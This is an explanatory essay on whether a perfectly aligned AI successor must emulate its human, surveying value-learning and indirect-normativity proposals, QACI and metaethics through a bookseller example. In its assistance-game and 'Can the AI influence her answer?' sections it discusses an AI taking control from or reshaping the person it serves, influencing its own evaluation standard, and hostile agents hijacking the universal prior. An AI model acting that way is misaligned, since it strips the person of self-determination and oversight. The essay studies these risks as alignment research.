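June Ku takes a more abstract approach in metaethical.ai, which defines an ethical goal for AI in computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it and assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it.

The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This requires a translation from brain states into states such as beliefs and preferences. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the criteria for choosing among them, including how much the algorithm compresses the brain's workings, whether its beliefs obey the rules of probability, and whether it chooses suitable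 means to its ends.

This last criterion is Ku's main answer to the cake problem. An algorithm that hates cake and always takes it chooses its means very badly, so it scores worse than one that likes cake. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, which is to interpret people as reasonably sensible. If charity counts for too much, however, the program will treat the bookseller's real mistakes as strange desires that she satisfies perfectly.

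Ku's second step is meant to correct the person's values by her own standards. The program simulates all the ways she might develop and combines the utility functions she would end up with. It gives more weight to versions of her that better satisfy her own criteria for deciding what to value, and to versions whose values haven't drifted for unrelated reasons, such as noise or mere association. A commenter objected that what counts as a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. Ku answered that a change is a distortion only if it doesn't come from the person's own higher-order standards, and that those standards may differ between people.

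A more ordinary gap in the definition was that it combined rankings of outcomes, which don't settle whether to choose a middling outcome or even odds of the best or the worst. When a reader raised this, Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover such lotteries too. The successor had the same problem when deciding whether to sell the shop.

Metaethical.ai relies more on a detailed copy of the person than Armstrong's proposal does. Ku, when asked whether it assumed emulations, said that the intended input was a causal model but that whole brain emulations "would likely also suffice". The second step also defines the person's values by running a model of her forward in time. A successor could still use the resulting utility function without being an emulation, so this does not prove strong upload necessity. But nobody could compute the definition as written, and Ku has offered no practical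 shortcut that avoids modelling the person in detail.

### Kosoy's measure of skill

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposes to infer an agent's utility function from its program. Each candidate function U gets a weight, which is higher if U is simple and if the agent is unusually good at pursuing it. The weight is 2^(−K(U)) divided by the probability that a random policy would score at least as high on U as the agent does, where K(U) is the length of U in bits.

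In an example with thirty afternoons of cake, a random policy tosses a fair coin each day. On a logarithmic scale, each candidate loses one point per bit of length and gains one point each time the chance that random choices would do as well halves. The lengths in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Length in bits | Chance that random choices do as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cake is better | 10 | 1 in 2^30 | −10 + 30 = 20 |
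| Less cake is better | 10 | Certain | −10 |
| Nothing matters | 1 | Certain | −1 |

The first candidate wins easily because of the extra assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. Simplicity alone would have favoured "nothing matters" and could not have distinguished liking cake from hating it. The extra assumption is sensible, but it gives the wrong answer for the bookseller who is trying to give up sugar, unless enough of her other behaviour shows that she is trying to give it up.

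In the full proposal, the machine must also identify the person it should serve. It considers hypotheses about the universe and works out which programs are running in it. It then looks for agents that could have prevented it from being created, and picks out its user from among them. It infers her utility function only from what she did before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants.

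The proposal depends on unfinished mathematics and on a reliable way to tell human beings from other agents. Kosoy also suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. That may be good enough for a safe assistant, but a *perfectly* aligned successor would need a reason to prefer one resolution to another. The proposal does not require putting an emulation in charge. In principle it treats the bookseller as a program to be identified, though a machine with limited computing power could work with a rough description of that program.

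### Assistance games

A machine could remain uncertain about the bookseller's reward while it acts, instead of settling on one utility function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game. The person and the machine share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes her actions.

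Suppose a customer makes an offer for one of the bookseller's rare books. The machine assigns an 80% probability to the bookseller needing the money, which would make selling worth 10 to her, and a 20% probability to her being attached to the book, which would make selling worth −20. Keeping the book is worth 0. Selling at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine can ask her first, it can keep the book if she is attached to it. The interruption subtracts 1, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and the machine asks. It does so because it is uncertain about her preferences, and needs no separate rule about consulting her.

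This depends on how reliable the machine estimates her answers to be. Suppose it estimates that she answers wrongly 30% of the time. Asking her and following her answer is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from selling without asking, so the machine sells the book. This serves her better on average if the estimate is right. But if the machine has treated her attachment to the book as confusion, it has acted without consulting the only person who could have corrected that mistake.

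Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this danger in another appendix. Earlier work had argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't always obey her. They add that such a robot would do best to take control away from her, or even change her until she pursued its idea of her reward perfectly. Their formalism can measure how far her new behaviour falls short of that reward, but they admit it doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

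So an assistance game still needs an assumption about the planner, meaning the way a person's actions depend on her reward. If that assumption is wrong, the machine can grow more confident in the wrong answer. Formally, the machine needs only its probabilities and a model of the planner, which can be a single line of mathematics.

Wyeth expects the model in a successful game to grow into a full emulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes the machine as a partial upload that knows it is incomplete and wants someone to complete it. Its willingness to accept correction matters mainly because this keeps the person alive until the upload is complete.

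Even if Wyeth is right about how the model would grow, a full emulation would not reveal the bookseller's reward. It would let the machine predict everything she would do, but the 2017 theorem already assumes the machine can do that, and all three explanations of the cake still fit. The machine could ask the emulation what she wants, but it would need to know when to trust the answer, just as it does with the bookseller herself. Otherwise it would have to stop inferring a reward and let the emulation decide.

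### Errors included

Letting the emulation decide avoids having to infer the bookseller's preferences. An accurate copy of her brain includes whatever leads her to take the cake, so nobody has to say whether it is a taste, a habit or a weakness.

An emulation of a person would keep her errors. If irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for a book, they will also affect what the emulation will pay, and an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than she does could make that mistake a thousand times as often. Its makers could try to remove the bias before switching the emulation on, but they would first have to decide whether it was a bias or a preference, and they couldn't determine that from her brain scan.

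## Can a specification refer to a person without running her?

The successor's builders could leave it to the bookseller to sort her biases from her preferences. They could define her values as whatever she would conclude if she had enough time, information and help to think them through. This is a specification by reference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of pointing to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

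People can use such a definition without first carrying out the reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That bound has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits, so nobody will ever write it out, let alone test every number below it. The definition still determines n, and mathematicians know a lot about it. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large N is close to N divided by its natural logarithm, and for this N the estimate is off by only about one part in 10^30. However, no known method could establish in practice whether n is odd or even.

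If the bookseller's conclusions are like n, a successor could be nearly certain that she would never approve of burning down the shop and still have no idea whether she would end up giving her first edition to her niece or to the museum.

### Her wish if she knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. His full proposal covers all of humankind and acts only where people's wishes agree, a condition that isn't needed for one person. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extend a person's judgement: give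 her more facts, let her consider more arguments, and let her know herself better, perhaps with more self-control.

Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong in cases harder than facts about boxes. The bookseller's volition has *spread* if it depends on chance, so that she might end up wanting either of two things. It has *muddle* if she would complain whichever she got. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is today. If her unimaginably distant future self would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons she can't now follow, Yudkowsky would have the AI stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes she has, but not fill her life with cheesecake. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

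Yudkowsky does not say how to compute any of this. He calls the procedure that turns a reading of Fred's brain into Fred's volition "the dynamic" and describes its workings as "something complicated". He expected that someone would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent, because writing it as an ordinary program would be hopeless.

### A woman, a computer and a number

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to write such a definition in mathematics. He believed the resulting goal was the first precise one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

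The first step is to pick out the bookseller. Her helpers put her in a closed room and record what reaches her and what she does in response, perhaps along with images of her brain. The definition then refers to H, the simplest program that fits this record. Nobody has to find H, because describing a search through all possible programs, shortest first, is enough to define its result, even though running the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a short online exchange, Christiano discusses the worry that minds are fragile, so that a slightly wrong description of one would produce nonsense. He thinks fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a wrong prediction and the observations rule it out.

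The second step describes an imaginary computer, T, with unlimited speed and memory. This is quite easy because the standard mathematical definition of a computer already sets no limit on memory. T receives whatever H types, and H sees whatever T displays.

In the third step, the hypothetical bookseller reflects. With unlimited computing power, she could make herself a pleasant place to live, with copies of herself or emulations of other people for company. When she finishes, she returns a number, U. Christiano said a single number would probably be enough, as long as the AI tried to make it high, though some readers had expected her to return a complete utility function.

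An AI could influence a number even though mathematics has already fixed it, because the hypothetical bookseller can use T to study the AI and let the number depend on what the AI does. For example, she might decide to return 1 if it keeps her shop open, 0.6 if it sells the shop for her niece's benefit, and 0 if it lets the town have the building. The AI is then in the same position as an agent facing Omega, the predictor in the coin puzzle. If it uses a decision theory such as UDT, which takes this kind of dependence into account, it will keep the shop open.

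In the last step, the AI acts without running H or T. It takes whichever action it expects to go with the highest U. Even if it is very unsure what U is, it can still avoid anything that people suspect the hypothetical bookseller would hate, such as torture. One reader compared this to a trade between the AI, which has power in our world but cares only about a number in another, and the hypothetical people, who control that number and care about our world.

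### Changing the question

Tamsin Leake proposed another way to pick out the human, called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). She offered it as an alternative to Kosoy's method of inferring a utility function because she found it hard to predict whether the mathematics of that method would pick out the right part of a user's mind. Leake works at Orthogonal, a research organization that plans to find a formal goal that would lead to a good world and to build an AI that can pursue any formal goal given to it. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for that goal.

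QACI refers to a stretch of real time between two pieces of data. Suppose the bookseller receives a file of a million random bits at nine on Monday morning and saves a reply by nine on Tuesday. The file is random so that nothing else in the world is likely to match it, which makes it easy to find. The definition then uses the reply she would have saved if the file had contained a question instead, such as how to judge the successor's possible actions. If one day is too short, she could put notes in her reply, and the next question could include them when she receives it on the same Monday morning. A chain of 36,500 such days would give her a century of thought.

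To make this precise, the definition has to cut the question out of the world, put another in its place, and find the answer in the changed world. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a mathematical function does this by splitting a world into the piece of data and everything else. The function would return garbage in the vast majority of cases. The hope is that the successful cases agree with one another often enough to stand out from the noise. Leake and Persson set out the full definition in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believe they have filled in most of its critical details.

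Christiano's version describes the bookseller's mind and connects it to an imaginary computer. Leake's version leaves her in her own room and body and changes only the contents of a file, so it needs no scan or separate model of her, but it needs a correct account of the physical world around her. Neither definition lists human values. If the person answering wanted only to fill the universe with diamonds, QACI would give the AI that goal.

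### A hundred years in a room

Readers of Christiano's proposal soon asked what a century of reflection would do to someone. One reader imagined spending the rest of his life in a box with an obvious moral question. He thought he might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Deleting the parts of the brain that produce resentment or boredom would not help, since those parts may also contribute to the person's values.

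Christiano replied that unlimited computing power makes the room far more comfortable than a cell. But the hypothetical bookseller could also use that power to entertain herself endlessly and never finish. Even if she kept working, small early decisions about her surroundings could change later ones, and building a world might change her character. She would also have to protect her own values while organizing a society of copies and companions, which another reader thought was far too much for one person.

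She would soon realize that she was hypothetical, too, since nobody really owns an infinitely powerful computer. Christiano admitted that this might change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. A commenter worried that if human values are largely selfish, the hypothetical people would direct the AI to benefit themselves rather than the people who built it. For a successor, this is the problem of indexical values again, since the bookseller and her hypothetical counterpart mean different women by "I".

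QACI avoids some of this, because each woman in the chain has been thinking for only a day and expects to go home. But the notes they pass along can still drift. Each woman has to trust a file written by another version of herself, whose work she doesn't remember, and she can pass on only what she writes down by the next morning.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the more basic objection that choices about the set-up are ethical choices. A hungry person is less charitable, which may be a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to be hungry may be part of what makes people care about others. How long to let the model think is a similar choice. These details matter only if they would change her answer. In that case, the specification describes what she would conclude under those particular conditions, and somebody has to justify them. One defence is to let her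 present self choose the conditions, because she can at least say which version of herself she would trust.

### Can the AI influence her answer?

The definition works because the hypothetical bookseller reasons about the AI, which lets the AI's decisions affect the number. Dai raised the problem that these decisions might also affect her thinking about how to calculate the number. If she predicts that the AI will behave badly unless she chooses an easy standard, she may choose the easy standard. This gives the AI a reason to be the kind of agent she would expect to behave that way. At first Dai considered this a strong argument against the whole approach.

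The reply was that while she is deciding on the standard, she should take no input from the AI and should not simulate it, just as she shouldn't run any other dangerous program inside T. In the shop example, she would first write down a rule (1 for open, 0.6 for sold, 0 for a library) and only then apply it to what the AI does. The AI could then influence the number, as it is meant to, but not the rule. Dai accepted that simulating the AI was no worse than simulating any other unsafe AI. He understood Christiano to think that the people inside T might later find it useful to relax this separation, once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

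In *an argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong user reported a further objection involving blackmail and said that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The user withheld the argument because the forum had banned the subject, so it is hard to assess. One reply was that blackmail threatens any AI that reasons about logical links, however its makers specify its goal. Another was that the hypothetical people could notice the danger and refuse to bargain until they knew how to bargain.

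These replies reduce the problem to whether the bookseller is competent. She has to be wise enough to know, early on, what not to think about, and few people of any profession could be confident of that. The definition might work better for a team of careful researchers, but it would then specify their conclusions about her values, and she would have to trust the researchers.

### Who wrote the shortest program?

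Christiano's definition uses the simplest program that fits the record, and that program might not be a model of the bookseller. This worry is about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many of these programs contain agents. A few short rules can generate a universe with rich structure, where creatures with preferences may evolve. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using short programs to make important decisions, they would have a reason to interfere with those decisions.

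Suppose two programs reproduce everything the bookseller did in the closed room. One contains the physics of our universe and directions for finding her in it. The other contains the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants have copied her behaviour into a spot that is very easy to find. The two outputs are the same for as long as the record lasts, but afterwards the second program produces whatever conclusions suit those inhabitants. If the second program is 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight of the first. If the definition uses only the simplest program, the second would need to be just one bit shorter to determine the result.

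People who have studied this possibility disagree about whether to worry about it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the creatures, who live inside programs, could neither use it nor simulate anyone who did. A reply in the same discussion is that they wouldn't need to, because programs that do the same job often differ hugely in efficiency, and the creatures need only a more efficient method than the people they want to fool are using. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a former sceptic recalls thinking that a prior that takes such interference seriously is reasoning well, so we should take it seriously too. The writer has since changed position, but only "somewhat".

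Nobody has shown how likely such a takeover is. The possibility is still a serious gap in a definition of *perfect* alignment, because nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. The builders could avoid the search by replacing H in the definition with a finished scan of her brain. They would then need whole brain emulation technology before they could write down the goal, although the AI would still not have to run the scan.

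### A goal nobody can look up

A definition can be correct and still be useless to an agent. Dai showed this with a variation on H. Suppose the builders replace the record of the bookseller's brain with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the record but practically impossible to reverse, and add an instruction to search for the record that matches it. The new definition picks out the same H and the same number U. People who know where the code came from can still tell that U is probably low if the AI tortures anyone. The AI can't work this out from the definition, because it can't recover the brain record.

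Christiano answered that the AI could learn about her from the outside, by borrowing the models that humans use to predict one another or by asking. Dai doubted that an AI with modest initial computing power could form a usable model of a human from brain images. He also didn't see what the AI could ask, since nobody had defined a word like "torture" in the AI's terms.

Kosoy later pressed a similar objection on computational grounds. She expects that engineers can build an agent only for goals whose values a learning program can estimate efficiently. In general, the best possible predictor for a goal needs outside help that is as hard to compute as the goal itself, and she saw nothing in Christiano's long reflection that a predictor could use. Christiano conceded that no known technique could build an AI around so abstract a goal, but pointed out that people manage to pursue abstract goals.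 Kosoy replied that people are good at guessing only about mathematical statements that have fairly short proofs. Christiano answered that even without such proofs, a person could try her best to maximize the result of an elaborate reflection, and would do well enough by gathering resources and staying alive until she knew more.

Christiano changed the definition nearly a decade after his first version, while working on how to get an AI to report what it knows. One reason was that Dai doubted an AI capable of acquiring power would also be able to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser reason was that the hypothetical people were so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

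The later version relies on questions that should be easier for a powerful AI to answer. Today's bookseller leaves the judgement to her later self, who is living an ordinary life under the AI's protection. That self leaves it to a still later one, and so on until one of them is ready to say what she wants for her future. The AI has to predict real people in futures it might bring about, which it must be able to do anyway. None of these selves has to sit in front of an infinite computer, and ideally none could tell that she was part of a definition.

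This version has its own problems. Dai pointed out that some of the later women might live in futures that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without learning to predict what happens there. The bookseller might also give a false report out of loyalty to her own life. Suppose that in one possible future the successor has sold the shop, and she has come to see that this was a mistake. If she says so, the AI will choose a different future and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say that she is content. Christiano wrote that it isn't really clear how to handle this. He also considered the general approach at best a fallback if nothing with more direct human feedback could be made to work.

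### Does working out her answer mean emulating her?

Even if someone solves these problems and the definition picks out the right woman in the right conditions, the successor must still work out what she would conclude. One commenter feared that it might use up the whole universe as computing material to run the definition. If running the definition were the only way to learn anything about her answer, Wyeth would have most of what he wants, since the successor would have to run her mind.

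But some processes, such as adding up the whole numbers to a billion, have exact shortcuts. We can also count the primes up to 100 without listing them. Simple divisions show that 78 of the numbers up to 100 are multiples of 2, 3, 5 or 7. That leaves 22, and removing 1, which isn't prime, and adding back 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 25 primes. More elaborate versions of this method have given exact counts for bounds as large as 10^29.

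A proof can also establish a fact about a program without running it. If every instruction in a program adds an even number to a total that starts at zero, the total will never be odd, however long the program runs. The bookseller's brain follows no such simple rule, so a short proof that she would choose the museum is very unlikely to exist. Proof might be more useful for the equipment around her, for example to show that T can't change her mind except through what it displays.

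Approximation replaces her with a coarser model. This model will reach the right answer if small errors shrink, as with the marble in the bowl. But if errors double every day, a model that starts out wrong by one part in a million will be completely wrong within about 20 days, and making it a thousand times more precise will delay this by only about 10 days. Even then, some features of the result can remain predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year still knows that July will be warmer than January.

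A successor can also act on probabilities. Suppose keeping the bookseller's shop open is worth 10 if she would conclude that it should stay open and 0 if she would conclude otherwise, while selling it is worth 6 either way. The successor should keep the shop open if the probability that she would favor doing so is above 60%. If a quick model of her gives a probability between 85% and 95%, a more detailed model is unlikely to be worth much, but if the range is 55% to 65%, it may be worth the extra computation. The successor would therefore model her in detail where the decision is close and the stakes are high, and hardly at all elsewhere.

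Mathematicians have proved that there is no universal shortcut. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that giving a computer more steps lets it solve some problems that no program could solve with far fewer. These theorems concern infinite families of questions, so they do not establish that any particular process, such as one woman's reflection, lacks a shortcut. For a single question with two possible answers, such as "museum" or "niece", there is always a very short program that prints the right one, but it is hard to know which program that is.

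Nobody has proved that a successor must run her, or that it can always avoid doing so. Whether it must depends partly on what it has to know about her. If it has to report each thought she would have on the way to a verdict, it needs something very close to an emulation. If it needs only her final verdict on the actions open to it, it can ignore every thought that doesn't affect that verdict.

A successor also wouldn't have to be reckless while it was still uncertain. Nesov worried that an AI whose values remained unknown for a long time might destroy the world while finding them out. Dai replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of the number could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This is reassuring only if the AI can reason about her at least that well from the start.

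### Running her and mentioning her

A will might instruct the executor to sell the shop "if my late accountant would have advised it". The instruction refers to the accountant, but the executor doesn't have to become him or bring him back to follow it. The executor can read the accountant's letters, look at the accounts and ask people who knew him.

A specification by reference can treat the bookseller the same way. One successor could be an emulation of her, having her thoughts and making her choices. A second could run an emulation on a separate machine and consult it occasionally, but make its other decisions some other way. A third could have a goal that mentions an emulation without ever running one. Deleting the emulation would destroy the first successor. The second would lose a source of information but keep its aim, and the third would be unaffected because it never ran the emulation.

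If the third kind of successor can choose perfectly, strong upload necessity is false, because that successor is not an emulation. The second kind would also refute the claim if we take it literally, but it wouldn't refute Wyeth's main point, since something would still be running her mind. A defender of necessity could answer that the third kind only replaces one difficulty with another. To mention her precisely, its builders need a scan, a record or a marked file that picks out her and nobody else, and they need to be sure that it does. That may be as hard in practice as building an emulation, which would support weak upload necessity, but the result still wouldn't be an emulation.

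The difference also matters morally. If an emulation of the bookseller is conscious, someone lives through the century of reflection it is run for, while a successor that only estimates what she would conclude may create no one. Kosoy acknowledged that her own approach could easily lead an AI to create minds that suffer, and thought that Christiano's carried some risk of this too.

The definition works best for questions like how large n is, and worst for questions like whether n is odd. To answer the second kind, the successor must either run something very like her or act on a guess, which will sometimes be wrong. Someone who thinks emulation is necessary could say that a successor that guesses isn't perfectly aligned. But if the target is what she would conclude after reflection, a newly started emulation doesn't know the answer either, and would have to reflect first or guess.

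## Does the answer depend on what values are?

If the successor's builders define the bookseller's values as whatever she would conclude on reflection, they must assume that she would reach a conclusion and that it would be right for her simply because she reached it. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions, which belong to metaethics, the study of what values are and whether there are facts about them.

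In the 2025 discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Dai suspected that Wyeth's case for emulation depends on a metaethical belief. Dai argued that if there are facts about how to turn a person's fuzzy wishes into exact preferences, researchers could find and use them, but that without such facts, emulating the person would be the only way forward.

### Six views of what values are

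Dai took these two possibilities from *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a list he published in 2014. He considers all six views plausible, and wrote the list partly to show how uncertain he was. He uses terms from academic philosophy, such as "relativist" for the third view and "subjectivist" for the fourth, but the table uses plainer names. Dai drew the implications marked "Dai" himself, and the rest are inferences from the views.

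| View | What it holds | For a formal specification | For an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal values | There are facts about what everyone should want, and most intelligent beings come to want it | It should aim at those facts, because aiming at human values would be pointless (Dai) | It may never find the facts |
| Partly shared values | Such facts exist, but they only partly govern what intelligent beings do, so each being mixes shared and personal values | It needs the facts and a description of what is peculiar to her | It has what is peculiar to her but may get the shared part wrong |
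| Correct translation | There are no facts about what everyone should want, but there are facts about how to turn drives, emotions and intuitions into preferences | It can use those facts once someone finds them (Dai) | For many people it may fail, because it would never find the facts (Dai) |
| Convergent reflection | There are no facts of either kind, so a person has to think until she makes up her mind, but her thinking leads to one conclusion | It is not enough without running her (Dai) | It is the only way to an aligned successor (Dai) |
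| Divergent reflection | As above, except that her conclusion depends on accidents, such as whether she drank a cup of coffee before starting | It has no single conclusion to refer to | It reaches one of several conclusions, partly by chance |
| No facts at all | There are no facts even about what is rational | It has no correct decision theory to build on | It keeps her way of deciding, which is neither right nor wrong |

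Dai classified Yudkowsky's position as correct translation, or perhaps convergent reflection. Wyeth replied that convergent reflection is "basically right" and added his point about the complexity of values.

One reader of the list couldn't see how those two views differ, since the correct translation might simply be to reflect. Dai answered that if there is a correct translation, someone could reflect until she was completely settled and still end up with values that were wrong for her. If there is no correct translation, her settled values couldn't be wrong.

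Suppose the bookseller's preferences run in the circle described earlier: she prefers an open shop to her niece's money, her niece's money to a library, and a library to an open shop. No utility function can fit her preferences until she gives up at least one of them. If there is a correct translation, it might require her to drop her preference for the library over the shop. She would then be mistaken about her own values if she instead dropped her preference for the shop over her niece's money, even if she felt content with that choice. On the convergent view, whichever preference she finally gives up is the right one.

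### If there is a right way to translate her wishes

The translation starts from D, the bookseller's drives, emotions, habits and half-formed intuitions, and applies the correct rule, T. Her preferences are then T(D). A successor that pursued T(D) could be perfectly aligned with her without thinking as she does, so strong upload necessity would be false.

T would work for anybody, so a researcher who had never met her could discover it. D has to come from her, and it is hard to collect because brain scans are unlabeled. T might help if it included a way to tell a drive from a mistake. But applying T could also take a lot of computation. For example, T could be the rule "give her accurate information and ten quiet years, then take her answer". A successor would then have to emulate her or predict what she would say. So a correct translation might make emulation unnecessary, but doesn't guarantee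 it.

Dai believes in such facts because he thinks there are probably facts about what is rational, and it would be odd if there were none about how to *become* rational. He is thinking partly of ontological crises, such as when the bookseller discovers that her mother has no soul to disturb.

The axioms of decision theory could rule out circular preferences without settling how to break the circle. This would not be so odd, because logic has a similar limit. If someone believes that every first edition is valuable, that her copy is a first edition and that her copy is worthless, at least one of these beliefs must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which one she should abandon. Dai's argument makes correct translation worth taking seriously, but nobody has produced a translation rule that philosophers accept.

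### If she can only make up her mind

Dai says that if convergent reflection is true, the only option is to emulate the person. He doesn't give enough support for this inference.

In his 2014 description of the view, anyone who wants to "become or build a rational agent" should think about which preferences they want their agent to hold. The bookseller could do this thinking in her own head and then write down the result. That would run her mind only on the brain it already runs on. She may die before she finishes, or her conclusions may be too big to state, but these obstacles are practical or depend on how complex her values are. They don't follow from the absence of metaethical facts.

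Another option is to specify the goal by reference. If her reflection would converge, a definition can refer to what she would conclude before anyone knows what that is. A commenter on Dai's essay *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* suggested that an AI that couldn't yet work out what such a definition amounted to might protect it and try to evaluate it later. Dai objected that the AI would need superhuman power before it could produce its first answers, so nobody could test it safely. The commenter proposed putting emulated people inside the definition and testing them by ordinary means beforehand. The finished AI wouldn't be an emulation, but its builders would need to know how to make one.

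Convergence also makes her conclusion easier to predict. If she would choose the museum whether or not she had coffee and whichever argument she heard first, then a model that got those details wrong should still predict that choice. But this applies only to her circumstances. A model that left out her attachment to her mother would be a model of somebody else, and might reach a different conclusion.

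Wyeth could answer that there is nothing to predict, because she creates her values by deciding. Carlsmith (2021) offers some support for this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value, and objects, among other things, that it makes people passive. He writes that you can't forever try to approximate the self you would become, because at some point you have to create yourself.

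If only the original human's actual decision counts, a successor gains no authority by predicting it. But an emulation that makes the decision isn't her either, at least while she is alive. She would have to accept its decision as her own, and she could accept a well-founded prediction in the same way. Carlsmith's complaint is therefore a reason to leave some decisions to her, but it gives the emulation no special standing.

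So convergent reflection doesn't establish strong upload necessity by itself. Wyeth also needs the earlier claim about complexity, that nothing short of her mind could produce her conclusions. Metaethics could still weaken the case for strong upload necessity, because if there is a correct translation, the complexity of her mind no longer decides the question.

### An emulation that never finds out

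Dai also reversed Wyeth's claim, defining "strong non-upload necessity" as the claim that no perfectly aligned successor *can* be an emulation. He thinks this becomes very plausible for many people if there is a correct translation. An emulation of the bookseller would have to do the philosophy needed to find the facts about her own values, and it might lack the ability or even the interest. Running the emulation faster wouldn't help if it would never take up the question.

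The answer depends on what the successor has to match. If it has to match the human's present choices, an emulation repeats her philosophical mistakes, but they don't make it less aligned. Dai's reversed claim applies if the successor has to match her correct values, whether or not she would ever recognize them.

Even then, "impossible" is too strong a claim about most people. An emulation could hire philosophers or ask a machine, just as the bookseller asks a valuer about first editions. Wyeth similarly replied that some uploads may work out how to complete their values, and others may at least work out how to build an AI that can do it for them, with plenty of time once the danger from AI has passed. He thinks that if nobody could manage even that, the situation would be rather intractable on any plan. Dai's claim still holds in part, because an emulation that delegates the question has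 to know whom to trust, and one with no interest in it will never delegate it.

Wyeth also denied that his plan depended on the metaethical assumption. His goal is to stop AI from killing everyone, and he didn't see why the plan would fail if some uploads never worked out exactly what they should want, since many people don't either. At worst, he said, someone would have to choose the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical competence. Dai answered that he was scared of people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars. He added that the public might oppose a group so unlike itself, since philosophically competent candidates would, for example, be atheists far more often than other people.

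Choosing competent philosophers might protect humanity from some mistakes, but it doesn't give the bookseller a successor with *her* values. Wyeth therefore defends his plan by lowering the standard from perfect alignment to survival. Dai noticed this and asked why someone aiming for survival wouldn't settle for an AI that cared just enough about people to keep them in a comfortable zoo.

### Advice from a perfectly informed self

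Long before anyone worried about aligning AI, philosophers were defining a person's good by reference to an improved version of her. Rosati (1995) named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She attributes the idea to Henry Sidgwick and its later versions to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On Railton's 1986 version, something is good for the bookseller if she would want her actual self to want it, were she fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation and free of errors in reasoning.

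The phrase "want herself to want" matters because what the adviser wants for the bookseller can differ from what the adviser wants for herself. The adviser, a perfectly informed version of the bookseller, would already know what her first edition was worth, so she wouldn't want to have it valued. But she would want the real bookseller, who doesn't know, to have it valued. A successor should therefore follow the adviser's wishes for the real bookseller. Likewise, an emulation that has reflected for a century may have acquired ambitions of its own, and those aren't the original's values just because a copy of her has them.

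Loeb (1995) argues that these theories are appealing because they combine two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected in some way to what moves her, and that her motives are better when she knows the facts. But the theories concern what is good for the person herself, and a successor would need more than that. The bookseller, for example, also cares about her niece, and would do so even if caring did the bookseller herself no good.

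David Sobel objected in 1994 that the idealization removes too much. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel argued that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in people's ability to value things as they do. For instance, much of the pleasure of a detective novel comes from not knowing who did it. An adviser who knows every fact in vivid detail can't enjoy one that way, and may be a poor judge of how much the bookseller should care about having a new one each week.

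According to Murphy, Rosati objects that the wishes of this hypothetical self would lack authority over the real one. Suppose the informed bookseller, having considered every possible life, recommends closing the shop and studying beetles. The real bookseller can reasonably ask why she should listen. Yudkowsky was trying to address a similar worry when he limited how far the AI should act on the wishes of her distant future self. The dispute continues, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) offers a qualified defence of theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences.

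*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies Sobel's objections to an extrapolated volition for one person. Readers pointed out that the philosophers want to say what a person's good *is*, while the builders of an AI only want a procedure that approximates it well. One reader added that a theory of a person's good can be as vague as its subject, just as a theory of heaps shouldn't give the exact number of grains at which a heap begins. A successor has less room for vagueness, because it has to send the first edition somewhere.

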